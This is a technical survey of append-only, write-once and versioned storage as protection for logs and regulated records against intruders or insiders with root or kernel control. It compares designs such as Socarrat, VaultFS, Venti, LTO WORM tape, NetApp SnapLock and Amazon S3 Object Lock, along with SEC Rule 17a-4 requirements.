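# Append-only and versioned storage as a defence against tampering by privileged software

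## Write-once records and the software that could rewrite them

Append-only and versioned storage are two ways of keeping computer records so that nobody can secretly change them. They matter most when an adversary may control the software that runs the machine, because that software can normally alter or delete any file on it.

A server's log is a file to which it adds a line for each login, command and error. An intruder who gets in through an employee's account on Tuesday may control the kernel by Friday. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and its code can override every protection the system enforces. The intruder wants to erase Tuesday's log entries because they show how the break-in began, and on an ordinary disk this is easy. Linux lets an administrator mark a file so that programs can add to its end but cannot change what is already there. However, an attacker with enough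 privileges can remove the mark, write to the disk underneath the file or reformat the whole volume, as Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador point out in *The Reverse File System* (2026). Tools that compare files with a known good copy do not help much either, because an intruder can change what the tool takes to be the good copy, as Strunk, Goodson and colleagues note in *Self-Securing Storage* (2000).

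The usual remedy is to move control over overwriting to a place the kernel does not control. The host is the computer whose records need protection. The store is the device or service that keeps those records and has its own controller and software, such as a disk drive, a tape drive, a small box on a USB cable or a server across the network. When the store is a device, its software is called firmware. The host can only send requests to the store, and the store's software determines how they are handled.

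If a kernel controlled by an intruder tries to overwrite Tuesday's log entries in a WORM (write once, read many) store, the request fails because programs can write data to the store only once and afterwards can only read it. In *SSC-3*, a discussion draft for a tape-drive standard, Butt (2004) describes an illegal overwrite as producing a write error. Versioned storage carries out the overwrite but also keeps the old contents. The log then looks clean to every program on the host, but Tuesday's entries remain in a history that the host has no command to erase.

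Append-only storage is the form of write-once, read-many (WORM) storage that suits logs, because a log grows line by line and a store that can only lock finished files suits it poorly. In WORM storage, not even the writer of a record can alter or remove it, as Carbunar and Sion state in *Write Once Read Many Oblivious RAM*.

The term WORM originally described media that physically resist rewriting. The dictionary of SNIA, the storage industry's trade association, still gives optical disks as the example in its entry *Write Once Read Many*. Jakubczyk (2021), in *Implementing WORM for backup protection*, describes a newer sense, in which software protects the data until a set date that nobody can bring forward. Code enforces that restriction, so the protection depends on who can change the code. Hsu and Ong (2004), in *Fossilization*, warned that the protection offered by different kinds of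 WORM storage varies widely, so a buyer learns little from the label.

Most stores also protect a record only for a time. For WORM storage this is the retention period, during which nobody may change or delete the record. Some laws then require the record to be destroyed. *An Architecture for Regulatory Compliant Database Management* (Mitra, Winslett and colleagues, 2009) cites a Virginia statute on records that contain social security numbers. A versioned store instead keeps overwritten data for a guaranteed time, called the detection window. If an administrator notices an intrusion after the window has closed, the store may already have reused the space that held the data the intruder overwrote.

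The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. NIST, the US standards agency, includes hardware, firmware and software in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*. For the append-only mark on a Linux file, the trusted computing base includes the entire kernel, which the intruder already controls. For a separate store, it includes only the store's controller, its firmware and anyone who can give it administrative orders. This is a large improvement, but those remaining parts still need a lot of checking.

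### Two adversaries

Two bodies of research grew up around these stores, and they assume different enemies.

Research on compliance storage responds to financial regulation. Mitra and colleagues take their cases from the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which require companies to keep certain records for years. Their adversary is an insider, such as a chief executive who wants to hide illegal transfers recorded in the company's own database. The company stores the record honestly, but later someone reaches what Mitra and colleagues call a point of regret. From then on, that person may take over root, the administrator account with full privileges, and send the store any command. The regret interval is the shortest time one can assume between storing a record and an attempt to tamper with it. Mitra and colleagues set it at zero for e-mail under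 the Commission's rule and suggest five minutes or more for financial records under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Hsu and Ong trust the company when it creates a record but not afterwards, because they see the purpose of record keeping as preventing people from changing history, not from writing it. They expect records to be mostly accurate when first written, for several reasons. The business needs accurate records to function. It also creates records all the time, so periodic audits can catch a faulty process. And hardly anyone knows, when a record is written, whether it will later prove embarrassing; a person who did know would do better to influence the events themselves.

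Sion and Winslett (2007), in *Towards Regulatory Compliance in Data Management*, were less sure of the assumption, calling it "a bit artificial" and observing that a malicious owner would simply not log the suspicious e-mails. Their doubt is fair, because Hsu and Ong's reasons fit an invoice, which one party has to send and another has to pay, much better than a message between two conspirators. The store cannot fix this, since it protects only the records that reach it.

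The intrusion literature assumes an attacker who controls the operating system from a certain moment on. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) states that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker captures the logging machine, because the machine will write whatever the attacker wants. Only the earlier entries are worth defending. Later work has kept this boundary, including *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for the audit trails of AI agents. *Timelock Drive*, by Rosenblum, Dong and colleagues (2026), presents the newest version of the model, in which the attacker controls the host's entire software stack, including privileged accounts, the operating system, the file system, drivers and backup software.

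Both literatures therefore divide time into an honest period and a hostile one, but they differ on what the adversary fears. The executive needs secrecy because, as Mitra and colleagues describe the regulations, detectable tampering leads to a presumption of guilt, backed by fines and prison sentences. Hsu and Ong conclude that someone tempted to destroy records wholesale would do better to safeguard them. They worry more about secret changes to a few selected records.

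Ransomware gangs, who make a victim's data unusable and demand payment, want the backups gone and, unlike the executive, do not mind who notices. Rosenblum and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of the organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had gone after their backups, and two-thirds of those attempts succeeded. A store that only exposes tampering may well deter the executive, but it does very little for a hospital whose backups have been destroyed.

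An outside intruder must find a way into the system, but a chief executive can go through its administrators, whom Mitra and colleagues describe as open to pressure and bribes. Hsu and Ong say a trustworthy archive must also withstand "conspiring technology experts".

### Five degrees of compromise

"The attacker has control" can mean quite different things, and a store that survives one of them may fail under another.

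1. *A privileged user on the host.* The adversary has root or an equivalent account and can run any command, but the kernel still works as designed. The difference can carry real weight. The database design by Mitra and colleagues needs recent data to be safe while it waits in memory, and relies on kernel changes that keep even root's programs out of other programs' memory. The adversary could get round this only by replacing the kernel and restarting the machine, which they judge hard to hide from the next audit.
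2. *The host's kernel.* File permissions, drivers and any versioning software inside the operating system now count for nothing, and the adversary can send the store every command its interface accepts. This is what "host compromise" means from here on. Strunk and colleagues and Rosenblum and colleagues both design for it.
3. *Administrator credentials for the store.* The adversary logs in as the store's legitimate manager, and no software needs to have a flaw. According to Rosenblum and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of attacks exploit human error to steal credentials. The danger lies in what a manager may do. A versioned store needs commands for setting the detection window and for erasing parts of the history, and Strunk and colleagues suggest tying them to a physical switch on the device or to well-protected cryptographic keys. If those keys sit on the host, a host compromise can hand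 them over as well.
4. *The store's own software or firmware.* This is store compromise. The compliance literature mostly assumes it away: Mitra and colleagues trust the WORM server to operate properly, and Carbunar and Sion assume that the server does not collude with a client who wants data altered. Strunk and colleagues argue that a single-purpose device with a simple interface is much easier to secure than a general-purpose computer. That is plausible, but it is no guarantee. Rosenblum and colleagues point to recent attacks that used flaws in a store's version management to delete old versions before their time.
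5. *Physical access.* The adversary can steal the store, swap its disks or destroy it. Rosenblum and colleagues leave this outside their threat model. Hsu and Ong answer it with locked rooms and a mirror copy at a remote site.

The list runs roughly from less power to more, but an attacker with one kind of access may lack those listed before it. Someone who has phished the password to a backup service has the store's administrator credentials without touching the host, and a burglar may have the disks but no password. A vendor's promise that "even administrators cannot delete the data" is therefore incomplete until the reader knows whether it covers the host's administrators, the store's, or both.

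### The continuous printer

Before any of these products existed, a careful administrator could send the log to a paper printer, so that an intruder who later took over the computer could not alter the entries already printed. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose, in an account he published in 1989.

Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues turned this picture into a threat model for Socarrat, their USB storage device for logs, and named it the Continuous Printer Model. Its central property is forward immutability, which means that nobody can delete or overwrite data once the store has committed it to disk. This protects only existing entries, so an intruder who controls the host can still add false ones or stop the logging altogether.

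False records are as permanent as true ones, which can help expose backdating. Mitra and colleagues worry about an adversary who inserts a record with an old date, such as one for a property transfer that never took place. On a paper roll, the forged record would come after the entries already printed, whatever date it bore.

The model's other property is liveness, which requires the store to commit data often enough to protect it before an intruder can alter it. Without liveness, immutability gives little protection. A printer that collected a whole day's lines before printing any would leave them all open to revision. In the example, Tuesday's entries are on paper well before Friday. The lines from the last moments before the intruder took control of the kernel are in doubt, and they may be the most informative in the log.

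Socarrat adds forward integrity, which lets an auditor check data committed before an adversary compromised the host or the device itself, and detect any change to it. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues stress that this differs from forward immutability, a property of the storage that prevents such changes. Forward integrity is a cryptographic property that makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. If an attacker takes control of the device and rewrites some of the records, immutability has failed, but the attacker still cannot forge the cryptographic marks on the genuine records.

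Socarrat offers the full printer guarantees against an adversary with root or kernel control of the host, provided the USB link holds. If the adversary has broken into the device itself or opened its case, Socarrat offers only forward integrity.

A tamper-resistant store blocks changes to existing records, while a tamper-evident store lets a later check reveal them. Cryptography alone can provide only tamper evidence. Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries, and that prevention takes hardware such as a WORM disk or a paper printout. Versioned storage offers some of both during the detection window, because it keeps the old entries and also records any attempt to remove them.

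Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody checks the log on a machine the intruder does not control. Socarrat's design assumes an auditor with an independent, trusted computer. If the check fails, the auditor knows to disregard the log, but the check does not restore the original records. If a store only resists tampering and someone gets past its controller, the altered records may look perfectly in order. Even if nobody gets past the controller, someone can hide a surviving record by altering the index that leads to it or the software that delivers it to the reader. For this reason, Hsu and Ong held that WORM storage alone adds effectively nothing to trust.

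## Finding the component that refuses an overwrite

Every write-once store has some component that stops an overwrite. A buyer should first find that component and work out who can change it.

According to Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues, Wang and Zheng proposed three categories of WORM storage in 2003. In physical WORM, the medium resists rewriting, as an optical disc does. Coded WORM enforces the rule against rewriting in low-level code, such as the operating system's device drivers. Software WORM enforces it in applications.

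Whether the code that refuses overwrites runs on the host or on the store matters most when the host is compromised. Wang and Zheng suggested putting it in either a driver on the host or the firmware inside the disk. The driver would use a second partition to record which regions of the disk already held data, and would block writes to them. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues criticise a similar patented method because an attacker with full control of the host could replace the driver. That objection does not apply to firmware, but disk makers keep their firmware closed, so outsiders can hardly modify it. Wang and Zheng gave some pseudocode but no working prototype.

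### Attributes and versioning on the host

Besides the append-only attribute, Linux has an immutable one. Nobody can change, delete or rename an immutable file, or create a new link to it. But the superuser can clear either attribute, and so can any process with the CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE capability (Card and Ts'o, *chattr(1)*, 2025). An intruder with root can therefore remove the protection without attacking the kernel, so the attributes fail against even the first of the five degrees of compromise. They also have no effect on a program that opened the file for writing before the administrator set them. They still protect files against ordinary accounts and carelessly written scripts.

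Samba, a program for sharing files over a network, has a WORM module with much the same weakness. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the host can disable the module, and that the files on the server can be changed anyway.

Versioning file systems let the overwrite happen and keep the old contents. Santry, Feeley and colleagues (1999), in *Deciding when to forget in the Elephant file system*, built one into the kernel of FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system. When a program changes a versioned file, Elephant writes the new data to a fresh place on the disk and leaves the old block alone. A user gets an earlier version back by giving the file's name and a date. Each file has one of four retention policies:

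- *Keep One* behaves like an ordinary file system and keeps no history.
- *Keep All* keeps every version.
- *Keep Safe* lets the user undo any change for a set period, such as seven days.
- *Keep Landmarks* adds a long-term history of important versions. The user can mark these, and the system also guesses at them, for example by treating the last version in a burst of edits as important.

The retention period in Keep Safe starts when a version is replaced or deleted, so if someone deletes a file that has not changed for a year, its contents survive for another seven days. This is the same idea as a detection window, but Santry and colleagues wanted to protect users from their own mistakes, and they let the user choose the policy. The host runs both the code that keeps old versions and the cleaning process that discards them, so an attacker in the kernel controls both.

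In *Design and Implementation of Verifiable Audit Trails for a Versioning File System*, Peterson, Burns and colleagues made the harsher assumption that an attacker could modify the disk at will. They thought the most likely attacker was the owner of the file system. They argued that blocking writes by policy was useless against such an attacker, who can change the file system's code. Encrypting the disk does not help either, since the attacker has the keys. They kept the history in ext3cow, a versioning file system for regulated records, and had it publish short authentication codes to a third party so that an auditor could check the history later.

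Zhu, Stillman and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Secure and Efficient Data Loss Prevention with a Retention-aware Versioning SSD*, count 5,870 reported vulnerabilities in 2023 that involved privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more rights than the system had granted. The count is at best a rough guide to the risk, because it covers many products and is weak evidence about any one kernel. They also give a more telling example, in which ransomware operators exploited a flaw in the anti-cheat driver of a video game, Genshin, to raise their privileges and shut down antivirus software. The driver had nothing to do with storage. Zhu and colleagues conclude that versioning belongs inside the drive, out of the operating system's reach.

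### Venti and the limits of hashing

Venti, an archive server from Bell Labs, appears to avoid the problem because its interface provides no way to overwrite a block. The address of each block is its fingerprint, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data of any length (Quinlan and Dorward, *Venti*, 2002). Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A program that stores a changed block therefore gets a new address for it, and the old block stays where it was.

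The scheme works only if two different blocks never share a fingerprint. For n blocks and a fingerprint of b bits, Quinlan and Dorward bound the chance of an accidental match by the number of pairs of blocks times the chance that one pair matches:

p ≤ n(n − 1)/2 × 1/2^b

Venti used SHA-1, for which b is 160. An exabyte of data in 8-kilobyte blocks makes about 10^14 blocks, and p is then below 10^−20. The bound covers only accidental matches. Nobody had found a deliberate match by 2002, but researchers produced one in 2017, so a new design should use a stronger hash function.

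To archive a file, a program stores the file's blocks, then packs their fingerprints into further blocks and stores those too. It repeats this until a single fingerprint is left, which is the root of the tree. Venti's archiving tool writes the root into a 45-byte file, however much data the tree holds. Anyone who has the root can fetch the tree from a server they distrust and check every block against its fingerprint.

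Suppose an intruder changes one line of Tuesday's log in such an archive. The fingerprint of the block containing that line changes, so the block that lists the fingerprint must change too, and so on up to the root. Anyone who wrote down the old root will notice that it no longer matches. But a hash function contains no secret, so an intruder who controls the whole machine can recompute the tree as easily as its owner. If the only copy of the root is on that machine, the intruder can replace it too, and the forged archive will pass every check. This is why Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues rule out running a Venti server on the machine whose records it keeps. The fix is to have someone else hold the root, as the scheme assumes.

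Fossil, a file system that archives its snapshots to Venti, offers append-only files, but their data can still be changed until Fossil archives it in a snapshot.

Running Venti on a separate server is much better, because clients can then only read and write blocks. The server's software is now the component that prevents the loss of old data. Quinlan and Dorward warned that bugs in Venti could let someone compromise the server, and that an automated attack might delete data on many servers at once, so even mirror copies might not be enough. Venti stores its data in large sections and seals each one when it is full. Because magnetic disks had no write-once protection, Quinlan and Dorward copied the sealed sections onto removable media.

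### VaultFS and the case for software alone

Caporaso, Bianchi and Quaglia (2024) claim in *VaultFS* that software on the host can protect files on ordinary disks even from an attacker with root. The claim is worth taking seriously because *VaultFS* blocks most of the bypasses that make the Linux attributes weak.

VaultFS is a kernel module, which is code that an administrator loads into the running Linux kernel. By default, a program can write to a file only in the session that creates it, and only beyond the current end of the file. Once that session ends, the file is read-only until its protection period ends. The module blocks direct writes to the disk underneath the file system and stops anyone from unmounting the file system before the machine shuts down. It also stops programs from mapping a protected file into memory to edit it there. The module has no unload function, so root cannot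 simply remove it. To keep logs, an administrator must turn on an option that lets programs reopen a file to append to it.

The protection period needs a clock that root cannot move forward. Linux does not offer a suitable one, because users and time servers can change the real-time clock, and the clocks that count from start-up reset to zero at each shutdown. VaultFS therefore stores its own counter on the disk and advances it every few seconds while the file system is mounted. A power cut can make the counter lose one interval, but this is safe because it makes the protection last slightly longer.

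Caporaso and colleagues state their threat model openly:

- The attacker can run any command as root.
- The kernel and its drivers have no bug that would let the attacker run code inside the kernel.
- VaultFS is mounted during start-up, before the attacker can issue commands.

The design defends against a privileged user on the host but assumes that the host itself is not compromised. It is doubtful that the two can be separated so neatly. On an ordinary Linux machine, root can load further kernel modules, and Caporaso and colleagues accept that a malicious module could tamper with the kernel and with VaultFS itself. They offer a switch that blocks further modules and recommend it for extremely security-critical uses. A buyer should treat the switch as compulsory, because without it a privileged user can compromise the host.

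With the switch on, the protection depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaw. Caporaso and colleagues think this generally holds on stable Linux distributions and that their model covers the great majority of incidents, though they give no incident data. The Genshin driver is a reason for doubt. The third assumption must hold again at every restart, so the researchers suggest using a network controller that keeps external connections closed until VaultFS is running, or starting the machine from an image on a remote server. These remedies are sensible, but with them the defence is no longer software on the host alone. VaultFS also uses ordinary disks, so someone who moves the disk to another computer can rewrite it there.

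The VaultFS experiments measured compatibility and speed, but the paper argues for the system's security without testing it. All seven backup methods tested worked, though two needed an extra setting, and copying a 3-gigabyte file took at most 10% longer than on ext4, the standard Linux file system. Making files undeletable also lets an attacker fill the disk with junk that nobody can remove. VaultFS can restrict writing to a list of approved programs, but that option is off by default.

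VaultFS would probably stop ransomware that gains root but not kernel access, and it adds little overhead. It does not protect against an attacker in the kernel, and its threat model includes no claim that it does.

### Discs and tape

The paper printout is the simplest physical medium, but it is a miserable way to search a year of logs.

Records on write-once optical discs were also permanent, and a computer could read them back. The operating system Plan 9, also from Bell Labs, used these discs for its archive before Venti existed. Quinlan and Dorward describe a file system, designed in 1989, that collected each day's changes on magnetic disks and then wrote a snapshot to a jukebox, a cabinet that mechanically swaps the optical discs. Two such file servers kept daily snapshots for a total of 522 user accounts for over a decade. Ken Thompson, one of Plan 9's creators, remarked that the jukebox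 was effectively infinite because by the time the group had filled one, it could buy another with twice the capacity.

The jukebox took several seconds to change a disc, which made some operations on old snapshots too slow to be practical. When the magnetic disks occasionally became corrupted, the server took several days to refill them and return to normal speed. Venti later replaced the jukebox with magnetic disks, which removed most of this delay but moved the protection from the jukebox's discs into software.

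The magnetic tape in a WORM cartridge is rewritable, so the drive has to block overwrites. According to IBM's *Data security on WORM media*, the drive's firmware in LTO, an industry standard for tape cartridges, detects a WORM cartridge, blocks changes to data already on it and keeps track of the last point at which new data may start. The manufacturer gives each cartridge a special format, so that a drive without the right firmware cannot write to it. Each cartridge also contains a memory chip, and IBM's *WORM media errors* lists a fault code that the drive displays when the manufacturer's data on the tape does not match the chip.

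This arrangement works well against a compromised host, because the host can only send the drive commands, and the drive returns the write error described in Butt's draft standard when a command would illegally overwrite data. It is much weaker against someone with access to the drive or the cartridge. Hartel, Abelmann and Khatib (2008), in *Towards Tamper-evident Storage on Patterned Media*, point out that a modified drive can still write to the tape, and so can a normal drive once someone has tampered with the cartridge. Sion and Winslett make the same objection to the tape-drive maker Quantum's claim that its WORM cartridges were tamperproof because each had an unalterable electronic key. The protection depends on everyone using a compliant reader.

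The drive's firmware is replaceable. IBM advises customers to upgrade a drive that does not support WORM cartridges. A buyer should therefore find out who can install new firmware on the drive, and whether the host can.

### A magnetic medium that heat alters for good

Hartel and colleagues wanted to combine the speed of a hard disk with marks that nobody could undo. They mention an IBM patent for a disk with a fuse in the wire that carries the write signal. Blowing the fuse is secure but makes an entire platter read-only, whereas their own proposal works on much smaller areas.

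The medium is a grid of tiny magnetic dots. Each dot is a stack of cobalt and platinum layers, none thicker than a nanometre, which makes its magnetisation point straight up or straight down, for 1 or 0. The device can flip the magnetisation any number of times. An electric current through the dot would heat it until the layers mixed. The magnetisation would then lie flat permanently, because no later treatment can separate the layers. To test whether a dot has been heated, the device reads it, writes the opposite value and checks it, then writes the original value back and checks again. If either check fails, the device treats the dot as heated. The test takes at least five times as long as an ordinary read.

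Heating is slow too, so the design uses it only for a hash. To seal a run of blocks, the device computes a 256-bit hash of their contents and physical addresses and burns it into the first block of the run. Each bit of the hash takes two dots, and the device heats the left one for a 0 or the right one for a 1. An attacker who later alters the records can compute the new hash but cannot write it over the old one, because changing a stored bit would mean restoring a heated dot. Heating the other dot as well would produce a pair that stands for neither 0 nor 1. A Venti archive on a single machine has no hash protected in this way, and Hartel and colleagues suggest heating the root of a Venti tree, which would protect everything below it.

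Nothing in this design stops an attacker from overwriting or erasing the records, which stay in ordinary magnetic form. However, even if a powerful magnet erased all the magnetic data, the heated hashes would remain as proof that records had existed.

Hartel and colleagues tested only the material and had not built a device. They heated samples of the layered film to six temperatures and measured how strongly the magnetisation kept its upright direction. The value stayed at 80 kilojoules per cubic metre up to 500 °C and fell sharply above 600 °C. X-ray measurements on a sample heated to 700 °C showed that the layers had mixed. The team did not yet know how long heating a dot would take or whether it would damage the neighbouring dots.

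### Swapped cartridges and a shrinking market

Someone can still replace a permanent medium as a whole. Peterson and colleagues call WORM storage insufficient on its own because an attacker can copy the records to a new WORM device and change a few in the process. Sion and Winslett list such replication attacks among the problems of optical discs. Comparing the tape with its memory chip can catch a cartridge with mismatched parts, but a second genuine cartridge would pass. The heated medium uses no cryptographic keys, so its hashes alone do not tie the data to one device. In each case the auditor needs some record of the original, such as a serial number or a hash, that the attacker cannot reach.

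Permanent storage is a problem when the law requires a record to be destroyed. Sion and Winslett note that optical discs do not support secure deletion. Hartel and colleagues considered encrypting records and deleting the key on the due date, or destroying expired data with heat, but thought a dishonest chief executive could abuse either. They preferred to group records by expiry date so that the owner can retire a whole device at once.

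Optical media's capacity has grown, but customers have moved away from it. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues trace that growth from a 2-gigabyte disc for a DEC drive in 1988 to Sony's third-generation products in 2020, which held 5 terabytes per unit. Sony discontinued those products in 2024.

Tape is still on sale, and an LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 terabytes before compression. In 2026 LTO, the programme behind the standard, still lists WORM among its features and allows users to append to a WORM cartridge until it is full. HPE sells LTO cartridges in both rewritable and WORM formats. These sellers' pages show that the product exists, but not how many people buy it. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues, who have a rival design, describe tape and optical media as largely confined to niche and legacy uses. They price an LTO-8 drive at about €4,000, against about €100 for the parts of a Socarrat device.

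A few smaller firms sell disks and memory cards labelled WORM, such as Greentec's WORMdisk and Flexxon's SD cards. They are more convenient than a tape drive, but the technology is closed, and Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues found it hard to get details of how the products work. A buyer may not be able to learn from public documents whether the medium, the firmware or a driver on the host blocks the overwrite.

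## Checking compliance archives and cloud retention locks

A company that must keep certain records unchanged for years can replace optical discs and tape with rewritable disks run by software that blocks deletion of a record before a set date. The store may be a disk array on the company's network or a service in Amazon's cloud. Either way, it is a separate machine from the host, so it can survive a host compromise. A buyer has to find out who holds the store's administrator credentials, who controls its clock, who can reach its management interface and, for a cloud service, who can close the account.

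### What Rule 17a-4 requires

Vendors design their strictest settings to satisfy regulators, and a common benchmark is Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The rule's text in the eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires these firms to keep their daily records of trades for at least six years and copies of their business communications for at least three.

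When the SEC (1997) wrote electronic storage into the rule, it required a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". Its original proposal covered only optical discs, but the final version allowed any medium that met the standard. The Commission also wanted to read the records without the firm's help, because the firm might have closed or might refuse to cooperate with an investigation. An outside party had to be able to download the records, and the firm had to keep the information needed to do so up to date or place it in escrow.

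Vendors then asked whether rewritable magnetic disks could qualify. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted them if control codes built into the system's hardware and software prevented any change during the retention period. It did not accept systems that only lower the risk of changes, for example with passwords or approval procedures. It also rejected systems that only keep a fingerprint of each record, because a fingerprint reveals a change but cannot restore the original. In 2019 the SEC also accepted software without special hardware, provided that it prevents changes.

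The SEC (2022) then added an alternative to WORM. A broker-dealer may now use a system that allows records to be changed if it keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion. The trail must identify the person responsible, if there was one, and allow the firm to re-create the original record.

Firms had told the Commission that their WORM archives were static snapshots that served no purpose except to satisfy the rule. They ran their business on other systems, and regulators usually asked for records from those systems too, because they were easier to search. But if the Commission's staff suspected that someone had altered a record, they would ask for the WORM copy. This makes the case for WORM stronger than the firms' complaints suggest, since the archive is meant for checking suspected alterations.

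Some industry groups wanted a looser standard that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because such a standard has no specific outcome that anyone can test. With an audit trail, an examiner can pick a changed record and ask for the original. The SEC designed the audit-trail requirement to give the same level of protection as WORM.

The audit trail probably protects records against a clerk who edits them through the normal program, but it is doubtful that it protects them against the adversaries in this report. The examiner's test shows that the system can re-create the originals of changes listed in the trail, but it cannot show that nobody removed an entry. The rule requires the trail to maintain "security, signatures, and data", which a strict reader could take as a demand for protection against administrators, but it does not say that the trail must be on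 another machine or out of the administrators' reach. If the records and the trail share one host, an attacker who compromises that host can reach both.

The WORM option protects against a record keeper who later wants to change a record, by removing the ability to do so. The audit-trail option can expose changes made by dishonest users, but only if the software writing the trail is trustworthy. A firm that chooses an audit trail can remove most of this dependence on the software by sending the trail to an append-only store.

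The trail also covers only final records. A firm's system may update its list of trades all day, but the Commission confirmed that the trail need only record changes to the finished daily record. An alteration made at noon may therefore go unrecorded without breaking the rule.

An archive cannot protect records that never reach it. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* mentions $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that failed to preserve business messages sent over unapproved channels. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* reports that the SEC's 2026 agenda includes a proposal on which communications relate to a firm's "business as such", so the rule may come to cover fewer messages or define them more clearly.

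### How a disk archive enforces a date

In the basic method, which the SEC described in 2003, the store keeps an expiry date or retention period with each record. Once the record's retention period ends, the owner may delete it and reuse the space.

Centera, a disk archive that EMC sold in the 2000s, combined this with the idea behind Venti, since a record's address was a fingerprint of its contents. Sion and Winslett reproduce EMC's account of how it worked. Each record had two parts, the content and a small descriptor file that pointed to it. The application that stored the record wrote a retention period into the descriptor. Once that period had passed, Centera let the application delete the pointer. When no pointers to the content remained, Centera deleted the content too. One version also shredded it on the disk.

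The application set the retention period and usually ran on the host, so an intruder there could have given new records a very short period. Centera would still have blocked early deletion of older records. For systems of this kind, the SEC recommended permanent retention by default for any record that arrives without a retention period. It also expected senior managers to approve the firm's retention settings. Neither measure helps if the software sets a period of one day instead of six years, so a store should also enforce a minimum.

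As with VaultFS, the date also depends on a clock that nobody can move forward.

SnapLock, the WORM feature of NetApp's disk arrays, therefore uses two protected clocks instead of the ordinary system time, according to NetApp's *Archive and compliance using SnapLock technology* (2026). When an administrator starts the system Compliance Clock, it copies the time from the hardware clock. Each new SnapLock volume (a separately managed area of storage) then copies the time from the system Compliance Clock into its own clock, which determines when the volume's records expire.

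This makes the clock's first setting very important. If the clock started a year fast, records with a fixed expiry date would lose their protection a year early. Before version 9.14.1 of ONTAP, the arrays' operating system, administrators could initialise the clock only once, so a mistake was permanent. NetApp now lets them do it again, but only if the system holds no SnapLock volumes and no volumes with locked snapshots. All volumes must also be online, and the recovery queue, which holds deleted volumes, must be empty. These conditions ensure that no protected record depends on the clock when an administrator resets it.

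Clock drift is harder to deal with. On the cloud and virtual editions of ONTAP, an administrator can let the Compliance Clock correct itself when it differs from the system time by more than 24 hours. An attacker can't move the Compliance Clock just by changing the system time by hand, because the clock corrects itself only while the system time agrees with a network time server. But the time server and the connection to it then become part of the trusted computing base. NetApp makes the administrator confirm that the servers are trustworthy and the connection is secure before the option takes effect. A buyer should check who runs those servers, since an intruder in the company's network may be able to reach them.

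Clocks can also run slow or stop. When a site with mirrored NetApp arrays goes offline, its system clock stops, but the volume's clock keeps running at the other site, so retention periods are not extended. A stopped clock, as in VaultFS after a power cut, is safer for the records than a fast one because it delays their expiry. The delay is a problem only for an owner who has to destroy the records on time.

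### SnapLock Compliance and Enterprise

An application can commit a file to WORM over the network, or the array can do it automatically. From then on, nobody can modify the file. Once its retention period ends, the owner can delete it but still cannot change it. A copy of the file does not inherit the protection.

SnapLock also has append-only files for logs. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues note that it handles appended data in 256-kilobyte chunks. If a log line averages 200 bytes, one chunk holds about 1,300 lines. A buyer should ask whether the lines in an unfinished chunk are already safe, because they could show how an intruder got in.

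According to NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP SnapLock*, SnapLock's Enterprise mode lets administrators delete data before its retention period ends, but Compliance mode does not. In Enterprise mode, a compliance administrator can delete a single file through a logged procedure called privileged delete, and an administrator can destroy a whole volume or wipe its disks. NetApp's *SnapLock feature in ONTAP 9* confirms that someone with root on the array can destroy Enterprise data early.

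Even in Enterprise mode, administrators cannot destroy the volume that holds SnapLock's audit log until its retention period ends. The record of a privileged delete should therefore outlive the deleted file, which makes Enterprise mode closer to tamper-evident storage where administrators are concerned.

Since ONTAP 9.13.1, a company can switch on a setting that requires several administrators to approve a privileged delete or a change to the default, minimum or maximum retention time. The setting is off by default. It is a good defence against one stolen password, but not against administrators who all take orders from the same chief executive.

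Data can also lose its protection when it is moved. ONTAP can move rarely used data from an Enterprise volume to cheaper cloud storage, but NetApp warns that SnapLock no longer protects the moved data, because a cloud administrator can delete it. Customers must acknowledge this in writing before NetApp permits them to move data this way. NetApp does not support such moves in Compliance mode on its own arrays.

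AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also rents out SnapLock in both modes. In Compliance mode, no user can delete a file before its retention period ends, or delete the volume while it holds such a file. AWS suggests testing retention settings in Enterprise mode first, which is good advice because a mistyped date in Compliance mode is as binding as a correct one.

### Amazon S3 Object Lock

Amazon's S3 service stores files, which it calls objects. Its Object Lock feature builds on versioned storage. When a program uploads an object under an existing name, S3 creates a new version and keeps the old one. An ordinary delete command only adds a marker that hides the object. Object Lock gives a version a retain-until date, and S3 blocks deletion of that version before then.

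In governance mode, a user with a special permission can shorten the retention period or delete the version early. In compliance mode, nobody in the customer's account can do either, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control. Users can only extend the period. A legal hold has no end date and lasts until someone with the right permission removes it, so a hold without a retention date is only as strong as the control over that permission.

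An administrator can still change a bucket's default retention, but the change affects only new objects. An attacker with the administrator's credentials could therefore leave future logs unprotected. Amazon gives customers no command for changing its clock, so the attacker could not set it forward to make existing locks expire early.

Object Lock does not support appending to a file, as Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues point out. A host has to send its log as a series of finished objects, so the newest lines stay on the host until the next upload. With an upload every five minutes, an intruder who takes over the kernel can rewrite up to five minutes of entries. Shorter intervals reduce the number of entries at risk but create many small objects.

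A compliance-mode lock also depends on the account staying open. If the customer closes the account, Amazon deletes its contents, including locked objects, after a waiting period in which the owner can reopen it. In a company with several accounts, whoever controls the central management account can close the others. The archive should therefore have its own account, with root credentials that nobody uses day to day and closure notices that go to more than one person. A copy with a second provider would preserve the data if these measures failed.

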